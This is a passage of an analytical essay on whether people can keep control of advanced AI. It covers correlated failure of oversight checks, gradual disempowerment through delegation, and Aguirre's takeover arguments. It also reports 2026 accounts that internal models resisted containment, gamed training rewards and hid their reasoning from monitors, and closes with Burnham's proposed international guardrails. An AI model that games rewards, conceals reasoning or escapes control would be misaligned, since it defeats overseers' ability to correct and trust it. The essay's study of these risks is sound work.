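Rost's most important finding for control is that safeguards that normally work independently would begin to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' understanding. Suppose three checks each catch 90% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the overseers cannot follow what the AI is doing in 5% of cases, and every check fails in those cases, at least one in 20 gets through. A fourth check of the same kind would fail in those cases too.

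People can sometimes override a system without understanding it. Patients can judge surgeons by their results, and a passenger who can't fly a plane can still refuse to board. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people can accept an authority based on its record, without following its reasoning. But they must be able to assess that record independently, which is difficult if the results take decades to appear or if the AI itself reports them.

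Computers could check the Riemann proof despite being far less capable than its author, because a valid proof has an exact definition that lets a checker find any error. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a good way to reorganise a ministry. Engineers can check some software as rigorously as a proof, but much of what a powerful AI might do could not be checked this way.

Speed creates a separate problem, even if the AI is loyal. In *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the rest of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff can each do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. By the time the executive has read a report, the situation it describes may have changed completely.

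Aguirre says meaningful human control requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The story of the slow executive is good evidence that people would struggle to understand a much faster system or override its individual decisions. It is weaker evidence that they would struggle to shut it down, because even a slow executive can close the company. But a faster system could do more before anyone decided to stop it, and people might no longer be able to manage without it.

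Aguirre also argues that trying to control a superintelligence would pit people against a faster and more strategic opponent, and that they would lose no matter what constraints they started with. This is a version of the claim that enough intelligence makes up for any starting position, so it needs the same evidence. He allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its abilities gradually and used formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), but he thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities.

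### Power that people hand over

If people give an AI power because it is useful, it doesn't have to defeat any safeguard or be highly intelligent. In Luuk's formula, a system with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control score of 0.05 has a total effect of 0.15. A system with an intelligence of 0.1, half the knowledge and a control score of 0.8 has a total effect of 1.24, about eight times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device. If it malfunctioned, people could lose data on a catastrophic scale, however limited its intelligence. A research model that could prove any theorem but could only send its proofs to one mathematician would be much less dangerous.

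People can also hand over power gradually. Suppose a government agency uses AI to recommend who should receive benefits. At first, officials check every recommendation and overrule one in 20. As the AI improves, they overrule only one in 1,000, and the agency stops replacing officials who leave. Ten years later, nobody there can decide a difficult claim without the AI. The minister still has the legal right to switch it off, but doing so would stop payments to millions of people.

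In 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors described this kind of process as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their society through many small steps, none of which has to be a seizure of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the process into stages in which people first transfer important authority to AI, then lose much of their ability to direct events, and finally lose any realistic way to recover it. They might still be alive and even prosperous at the end. People can delegate without reaching that point if they keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. In the example, the agency kept the right to decide but lost the option of replacing the system when its experienced officials left.

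The better an AI is at a job, the more reason people have to let it do the job alone. Control would then depend on intelligence, contrary to what Luuk's formula assumes, even if no AI ever broke a rule or deceived anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from start to finish. They think the risks will act as a natural check, because such systems are harder to understand and control. That should work when a loss of control quickly leads to damaging errors. It may not work in the benefits agency, where the AI makes fewer errors than the officials did and each reduction in staff saves money. The agency loses the ability to change course, and the public bears the harm years later. A law could require the agency to keep enough trained officials to run the service, but the agency would be paying people it seldom needed.

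Aguirre goes further and argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly absorb power instead of granting it. A tool makes its user more powerful, but an autonomous AI takes over decisions its user would have made. Aguirre concludes that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating, because the winner would not control it for long, if at all. He thinks competition makes losing control more likely, since each company or country has a reason to delegate more to AI before its rivals do.

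But delegating decisions doesn't always mean losing power. Rulers have long depended on officials who knew more than they did, and an obedient superintelligence could make its owner far more powerful than everyone else. The owner might choose the goals while understanding little of how the AI achieved them. Aguirre's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that people have no time to review, and weaker for broad choices that a person could make once and leave the AI to carry out. But even those choices would become less meaningful if the owner relied on the AI to describe the options.

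### What companies and governments said in autumn 2026

By November 2026 the leading AI companies were debating whether they could control the systems they had already built. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with these debates, reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the sources say they have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Training that rewards success also teaches models to find unintended ways of scoring well, and more advanced models reveal less of their reasoning to the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

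The sources know the systems well, but they are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than others to speak to a journalist. Their account is evidence that control becomes harder as models improve. It is weaker evidence of how much power an uncontrolled model would gain, because getting past a restriction in a test is much easier than acquiring money and equipment and getting people to obey.

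Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They are also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost.

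Anthropic's reply makes sense if control matters more than the number of users. A model that writes a company's code and helps train its successor may have more important access than a chatbot that answers questions for millions of people. Keeping the model internal also leaves the few people who run the company in control of its abilities. Some of the employees Mills describes already fear that executives will put profit before safety.

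Stopping the training of stronger models would limit intelligence itself. Luuk doubts that this is the best safeguard, because another developer could build the stronger system anyway and a weaker system with wide access could still do great harm. An agreement among governments could in principle stop other developers, but it would not prevent harm from weaker systems.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

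- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail combines alignment, monitoring and the power to intervene, so Narayanan and Kapoor could support it, and so could their critics. Their agreement would not show that anyone knows how to achieve it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

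*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. In it, the institute says that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The institute considers it highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

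A right to step in could also become a formality, as it did for the minister in charge of the benefits agency. To prevent this, an agreement would have to ensure that people keep the time, expertise and alternatives they need to exercise that right. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
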